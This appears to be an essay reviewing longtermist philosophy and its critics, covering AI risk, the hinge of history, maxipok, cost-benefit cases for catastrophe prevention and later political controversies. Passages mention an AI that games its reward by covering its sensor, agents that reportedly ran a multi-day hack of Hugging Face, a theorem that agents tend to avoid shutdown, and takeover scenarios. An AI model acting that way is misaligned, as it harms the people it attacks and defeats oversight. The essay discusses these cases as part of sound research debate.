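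One might reply that AI systems won't share these scruples, because training will give them the wrong goals. Thorstad agrees that this will happen to some degree. One system, rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. But an AI that liked green tea slightly too much would also have the wrong goals, and the argument only works if AI systems care so little about people that they would accept a catastrophe. Thorstad thinks language models understand morality too well for the old examples to apply to them. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

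Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which says roughly that most ways of assigning values to outcomes favour keeping options open and therefore avoiding shutdown. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways to assign a criminal's values, but doesn't make him any more likely to be a criminal.

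The criticism of the theorem is convincing, but the exchange with GPT-4o is weak evidence. A model's answer to a question about a monstrous plan may be a poor guide to what an agent does over several days with real tools. Coefficient Giving mentions an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong, although the hack was far less extreme than world domination.

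Thorstad concludes that doubts about AI risk may make causes such as poverty and global health relatively more attractive. That could well be right for someone who relies on the restricted estimate, because if AI were excluded, the next best option in Greaves and MacAskill's table would be pandemic preparedness, which falls just short of bednets. However, showing that an argument for AI takeover fails doesn't show that the probability is below the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assume for all AI catastrophes. The entrenchment scenario also doesn't depend on power-seeking machines, since it requires only a power-seeking human, and such people have been common in history.

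### The hinge of history

Even if AI is very dangerous, longtermists might do more good by investing their money and spending it at a more decisive moment. At a 5% real return, a fund grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that impartial altruists should generally invest, because we probably don't live at the most influential time. The phrase "hinge of history" comes from Parfit, who thought we do live at that time. MacAskill measures people's influence by how much expected good they can do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. On this measure, living at the hinge of history means being among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

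MacAskill's first argument is that any given person is very unlikely to be among the most influential who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior probability that you are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely if you are that influential than if you aren't. A decent randomised trial gives a factor of about three, and the arguments about AI are informal. MacAskill thinks it much more likely that our reasoning has gone wrong somewhere than that we are so influential.

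The second argument is inductive. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that torture was an acceptable way to treat heretics. Such a person would have done better to leave their money to us than to spend it trying to improve the far future. Since knowledge and morals have kept improving, we should expect our successors to spend money better than we can.

MacAskill grants that our time is unusual in some ways. Everyone still lives on one planet, so a given sum is a relatively large share of all resources. Economic growth is also too fast to last. If the economy grew 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would reach 10¹⁹ times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. But these facts suggest only that the most influential people may live within the next few thousand years, which is no reason to spend everything now.

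Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that the first argument leaves out the possibility that made Parfit call this time decisive. MacAskill's hypothesis includes the claim that humanity will survive to have a vast future. If we knew that claim was true, preventing extinction would not be urgent. If we allow that humanity may die out soon, the prior is much higher. Let N be the number of people to come, in millions. The prior should be the average of 1/N over all possible futures, which is very different from 1 divided by the average N. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, that alone adds 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. This is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

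For deciding when to spend money, it makes more sense to ask about generations than individuals, and the prior is then at least 10%. If we are the last generation, there is nobody to save the money for.

Mogensen also finds the inductive argument unclear about what counts as investment. MacAskill includes time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists, but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending. It's hard to see why the two should be classed differently. And if investment means using resources for the sake of the distant future, everything a longtermist funds is an investment.

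MacAskill has since largely changed his mind. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had informally compared people who extrapolate broad historical trends with people who reason about underlying mechanisms, and found that the second group had done better on COVID-19, solar power and AI. He also argued that the next five to ten years should bring unusually fast progress, because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

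This supplies an argument for focusing on this decade rather than some later century, which the 2020 paper described as missing. The informal track record is less impressive because people tend to remember the forecasts that came true. MacAskill says he wishes he had tested it more formally, and he acknowledges that superforecasters don't share many of his views.

### Maxipok and the world government

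Longtermists who put AI first still disagree about what they should try to achieve. Bostrom proposed, as a rule of thumb he called maxipok, that people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example where maxipok leads to the wrong choice. In it, advanced bioweapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future is worth 1 when humanity survives without a world government and 0 when it goes extinct, the expected value is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 without the government and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 with it. Under maxipok,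 the government is still the better option because it lowers the risk of extinction.

The paper divides the effect of any action into two parts. Suppose an action changes the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe from P₀ to P₁, and the expected value of the future, if we avoid one, from K₀ to K₁. The total gain is

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the gain from reducing existential risk. The second is the gain from trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is if no existential catastrophe occurs. In the example, the terms are 0.01 and −0.05, so the world government results in a net loss of 0.04. If the initial risk were 5%, the two options would be equally good. If it were one in six, Ord's figure for total risk this century, a government that removed all of it would do much more good than harm.

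Maxipok would still be a good guide if likely futures were either very good or nearly worthless and nothing we did could produce anything in between. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy and considers three defences of it.

Bostrom suggests that any sufficiently good civilisation may move towards the best one over time. An economic argument for the same conclusion is that people's selfish wants run out faster than their moral ones, so once they are rich enough, they will spend almost everything extra on doing good. But some selfish wants, such as living as long as possible, may never run out, and people with mistaken moral aims might spend their wealth on filling the galaxy with temples to their god. A dictator might learn what was good and not care, or make sure he never heard an argument that could change his mind.

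Another defence is that value has a ceiling. A hundred billion people with wonderful lives might already be close to as good as things can get, so most decent futures would be about equally good. It's much harder to believe that badness has a limit too, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. But if goodness has a low limit and badness has none, even a tiny chance of a galaxy-sized hell makes humanity's survival bad in expectation. On that view, we should perhaps promote extinction, contrary to maxipok.

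The last defence is that every other use of resources may be worth almost nothing compared with the best one. The paper takes no position on this but replies that different groups may divide up space. If one group puts a tenth of all resources to the best use, the future has about a tenth of its possible value. This is the most persuasive reply, because it needs no theory of what the best use is.

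A defender of maxipok could instead say that only extinction has permanent effects, while the effects of dictatorships and changes in values eventually fade. But this would also remove the reason to prevent an AI takeover, since a machine civilisation that replaced us would still be of human origin.

None of this shows how to make the future better. The 5% loss in the example is an assumption, and in reality it would be very hard to settle whether a world government would make the next million years better or worse. The effect of extinction is much less uncertain. Cluelessness is therefore a stronger objection to trajectory changes than to efforts to keep humanity alive, and maxipok may still hold as a practical rule even if Dichotomy is false.

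### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill argues for trajectory change. Suppose the chance of surviving this century without an existential catastrophe is 80%, but the future we get if we survive is only 10% as good as the best feasible one. These numbers are close to MacAskill's own views. Eliminating the risk would raise the expected value of the future from 8% to 10% of the best feasible, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it from 8% to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Raising the quality of the future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

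MacAskill adds that a world that needs saving is more likely to be badly run, so its future may be worse than average. He also thinks people neglect flourishing more than survival, because nearly everyone has selfish reasons to avoid a catastrophe. Lock-in may also come soon. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay in the series, he estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future, and that most of this reduction will come from events other than extinction or AI takeover.

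The factor of 36 compares completely solving each problem, and nobody has a complete solution to either. If an extra dollar solves 36 times as large a fraction of the survival problem as of the flourishing problem, the two are equally good uses of money. MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest objection and claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar in value. He suggests preventing concentrations of power and improving decisions about space and the rights of digital minds, among other things. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and treaties that expire unless countries renew them. These proposals don't require knowing what the best future looks like.

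### Preventing the worst, and taking time to think

Some longtermists care most about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. A future can be much worse than an empty one. For example, a ruler who wanted the grandest possible temples might create vast numbers of digital workers to build them. Those workers might be conscious, and he might not care whether they suffered. MacAskill estimates that, given our moral uncertainty, suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. If suffering and happiness are equally intense, a future is worse than nothing when suffering makes up more than one-fifth of its experience at a weight of 4, or more than one-eleventh at a weight of 10.

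MacAskill still suspects that work on making good futures better should generally take priority. He expects missed opportunities to create good things to be more common than the creation of bad ones, and he notes that many people who focus on s-risks have concluded that they are clueless about how to reduce them. The second point doesn't favour his programme much, because it's also unclear how to make a good future better.

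Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. It would then enter a long reflection, perhaps lasting centuries, in which people worked out what kind of future was worth having before doing anything irreversible. This is appealing if we think that people in 1600 would have made terrible choices for us, since we might choose just as badly for our descendants. MacAskill has a similar aim, viatopia, which is a state from which society can guide itself to a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia.

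The arguments against convergence in *Beyond Existential Risk* also count against the long reflection. Centuries of debate might not produce agreement, and people who discovered what was right might still prefer to do something else. Someone would also have to stop people from settling space or building a superintelligence in the meantime. Hanson complains in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power would have to be at least as strong as the world government in the bioweapons example. It would also have to give up control when the reflection was over, even though it would probably have a large say in when that was.

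## Whether work on AI risk needs longtermism

Few electorates would agree to put major changes on hold for a few centuries of reflection, but most work on AI risk requires much less. It should appeal even to people who never think about the far future, since an AI catastrophe could kill them. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, another chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the danger to people alive today is reason enough for governments to spend far more on preventing catastrophes than they do.

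### What safety is worth to people alive now

Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's 2020 estimates of the risk over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the combined risk is 17%. Spread evenly over the century, this comes to 1.85% per decade. They assume that any of these catastrophes would kill at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people. An American's risk of dying in one is then about 1% over ten years, after allowing for people who would die of something else first. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

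These inputs are now six years old. In 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a thermonuclear war before 2070 at 11%, and their answers implied a 7.6% chance that an engineered pathogen would cut the human population by at least a tenth by 2100. Estimates for AI vary widely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that we all die at about 50%, though that is one person's judgement.

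The expected date of advanced AI matters as much as the risk it brings. Ord got his 10% by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. If someone keeps the 20% but gives even odds to human-level AI within ten years, and expects any catastrophe to follow quickly, the risk from AI alone is 10% this decade, more than five times Shulman and Thornley's figure for all three dangers.

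US agencies value safety by what people will pay for it. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one life, which is the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation uses. Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes vaccine research, wastewater monitoring, arms control and AI safety research, costing under $400 billion over ten years. They suppose it would lower the decade's risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each.

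Even if all the benefit comes at the end of the decade and we discount it at 7% a year, it is still worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test without counting foreigners or anyone unborn. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. Using that figure, a central value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

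The weak point is the estimate of how much the package would reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley claim that it would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 worlds like ours, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. That figure is a judgement, and on their most cautious assumptions the package fails the cost-benefit test if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points. Also, only about $10 billion would go to AI, so a good result for the whole package is only weak evidence that the AI spending is worthwhile.

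The same method can be applied to AI alone, using Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion of spending lowers the risk by one in 100,000. At $7 million per life, that reduction is worth $12.7 billion to Americans before discounting. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit still exceeds the cost if the catastrophe would otherwise happen within about 37 years. So the guess that made AI spending look 4,000 times as good as bednets to a longtermist also makes it worthwhile for selfish taxpayers. Both arguments fail, though, if $1 billion can't lower the risk that much.

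### Why the longtermist argument overshoots

Shulman and Thornley also think that democratic governments can't use the best-known longtermist argument, because it would justify policies so extreme that voters would vote out any government that adopted them. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, almost any sacrifice is worth a tiny reduction in existential risk. A government that believed this might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, and build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It would pay for this by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care and parks.

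They argue that such a government wouldn't gain much extra safety anyway, because the best ways to reduce existential risk already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later measures add less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, but halving the other one afterwards cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

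This leaves a smaller role for longtermism. Refuges that help a few survivors rebuild civilisation would save hardly anyone alive today, so an ordinary cost-benefit test gives little reason to build them. Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund such projects to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for posterity. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the total would be $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists could try to raise that figure through persuasion. In one survey, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

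Some longtermists deny that their view demands extreme sacrifices, such as building underground colonies. You can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still limit what a government may force on its citizens, just as you can believe that foreigners matter equally without wanting to bankrupt your own country to help them. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggested that the world might eventually spend 1% of its income on existential risk. This is a good defence of longtermists, but a finance ministry also needs to know how much safety $1 billion has to buy. It can estimate that with cost-benefit analysis, however crudely, but not from a limit on sacrifice.

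Shulman and Thornley's case has a bigger gap. They say that a policy for present people would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, but their calculation puts a price only on deaths. It would give almost no weight to preventing an AI-backed dictatorship that killed few people and lasted a million years, or to making the future excellent rather than mediocre. Longtermists therefore need longtermism more to justify their work as they turn from survival to trajectory change.

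Some longtermists would rather change whose interests governments represent. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), Tyler John and MacAskill propose citizens' assemblies that would speak for future people, and eventually a legislative chamber devoted to them. Wales already has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise public bodies but not overrule them. Under Shulman and Thornley's scheme, governments would give future people only as much weight as living voters want. A chamber for future generations could give them more, but future people can't vote out a representative who misjudges their interests, and if the cluelessness objection is right, nobody alive today can reliably spot the mistake.

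### People alive now may want AI sooner

Selfish taxpayers don't want AI to kill them, but they also want it to cure cancer soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what follows if only the interests of existing people count. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it now with a risk x of disaster raises life expectancy if

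(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

A second model allows for waiting. Every year of delay gives the average person about a 1 in 40 chance of dying before the launch, but safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining AI risk. It makes sense to wait until the yearly fall in risk no longer makes up for the deaths. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, that point comes when the risk is about 19%. The best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these:

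| Share of risk removed per year | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

The same model gives very different answers for a longtermist, for whom the main drawback of delay is that something else might destroy civilisation in the meantime. Suppose that danger is 3% per century, Ord's figure for pandemics, and that a successful launch would end it. With an initial AI risk of 20% and research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about 40 years instead of 8 months, and the risk at launch is 0.3% instead of 19%.

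Present people have reason to accept somewhat less risk than the 97% figure suggests. Most of the benefit in Bostrom's model comes centuries from now, so people who discount future benefits have less reason to gamble. At the 7% discount rate in Shulman and Thornley's most cautious calculation, the highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to about 26%. Many people would also refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom includes this kind of caution in a later version of the model, and it lengthens many of the delays, mostly by modest amounts.

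The old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, while someone young and comfortable has less to lose by waiting. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off therefore favours launching earlier.

His more detailed models assume that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He also warns that a pause can backfire, for example by exempting the military or by letting computing power accumulate so that progress is explosive once the pause ends.

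In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent. Bostrom said in the paper's online discussion that he wouldn't argue that its person-affecting stance is correct, only that it may be one component of a more plausible view. That is a large concession, since most people would presumably mind human extinction even if everyone alive had a long life first. But the paper shows that dropping longtermism can change the advice. Someone who cares only about people alive today can still agree with a longtermist about funding safety research, which delays nothing, but they may disagree sharply about whether to stop building AI for forty years.

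### The people and the money

Public arguments about longtermism have rarely been about discount rates. *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022 with publicity that philosophers seldom get, including a *Time* cover and a long profile of MacAskill in *The New Yorker*. Elon Musk called it "a close match for my philosophy." Reviewers were divided. The philosopher Kieran Setiya, in *Boston Review*, objected to the book's claim that it is good to create happy people, but many other critics were more worried about who liked the book than about its argument.

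They soon had better reasons to worry. Beckstead was by then running the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist foundation financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and MacAskill was advising it. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The fund's team resigned and warned that it probably couldn't honour many of its grants. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

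Bankman-Fried's fraud doesn't change how large the future could be, and MacAskill rejects doing harm for the sake of good consequences in his book. But one of Bankman-Fried's opinions is relevant to the argument. In a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said he would take a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one, and would keep taking it. After ten rounds, the expected value is 22% higher than at the start, but the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840. Anyone who simply maximises expected value has to accept this bet, so it is a fair objection to the version of longtermism that simply maximises expected value.

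The academic institutions have also closed. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, shut down in 2024 (Al-Sibai 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*), a year after a racist email he had written in the 1990s came to light. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, where Greaves, MacAskill, Mogensen, Tarsney and Thorstad had worked, closed in 2025.

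The money has lasted better. Coefficient Giving's AI budget, for example, is growing. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Critics can reasonably ask whether that grant made the world safer or helped start an AI race. This is partly an objection to the funders' judgement, but the grant is also a real example of the cluelessness problem.

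The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attack the whole intellectual tradition that includes longtermism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and argue that its discriminatory attitudes survive in the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their view, companies use talk of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also argue on engineering grounds that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, because nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything.

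In a 2023 response to an earlier version of the critique, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh complained that the label lumps together movements with very different politics and treats them as something like a conspiracy. They have a point, since the label covers both people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who want to ban it. The history doesn't show whether future people count or whether AI is dangerous. It may be a reason to check whose idea of a good future longtermists have in mind, especially if they hope to lock one in. The engineering argument is the strongest part of the paper, and a longtermist who fears AGI could accept all of it.

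The attacks of autumn 2026 came from the opposite political direction. After several heads of AI companies called for slower development in September, President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Scribner reports. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. According to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), a memo that circulated in the White House accused the movement of putting "future hypothetical people over the living" and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the people who built its network. Amodei says he isn't a member.

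The objection about hypothetical people is a real and fairly standard one against longtermism, but it doesn't work against AI safety if Shulman and Thornley are right that the living have reason enough to want it. The public doesn't seem to need longtermism to worry about AI, either. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

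Gyauch-Lewis (2026) makes a similar attack from the left in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, arguing that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Even if this were true of all of them, it wouldn't show that the movement's argument is wrong.

Peter Singer defends effective altruism in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026) by pointing to $1.4 billion in donations that should save over 340,000 lives. That is about $4,100 per life, almost exactly the cost of saving a life with bednets that Greaves and MacAskill argue longtermist spending can improve on. Singer's argument is a good defence of effective altruism, but it doesn't support longtermism.

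One recent critic, Dan Hendrycks, runs the Center for AI Safety and is himself very worried about extinction. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) argues that utilitarians at AI companies are an insider threat. If total wellbeing is what matters, a universe full of blissful AI systems could be better than one with humans in it. If the public voted to keep humans in charge permanently, a utilitarian might see this as a disastrous lock-in and release an AI system to prevent it, even at some risk of human extinction.

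Hendrycks is right that the total view can favour replacing humanity, and longtermists whose arguments rely on huge numbers of digital minds should say what they think about that. His evidence that anyone would act on it is weaker. It is mostly personal ties between effective altruists and AI companies, along with one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of the people he names want humans to die out.

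His alternative, Eigenism, weights each person's wellbeing by how closely connected they are to you. Commenters on the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* reply that this could also excuse racism, and that slave owners would have disliked the conclusions of impartial ethics too. Both replies are fair, but they don't address his worry that a few people might gamble with everyone's lives. Shulman and Thornley's proposal comes closer to addressing it, by asking longtermists to commit to policies that their fellow citizens would pay for, and not to lobby privately for more. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether someone inside an AI company was keeping that commitment.
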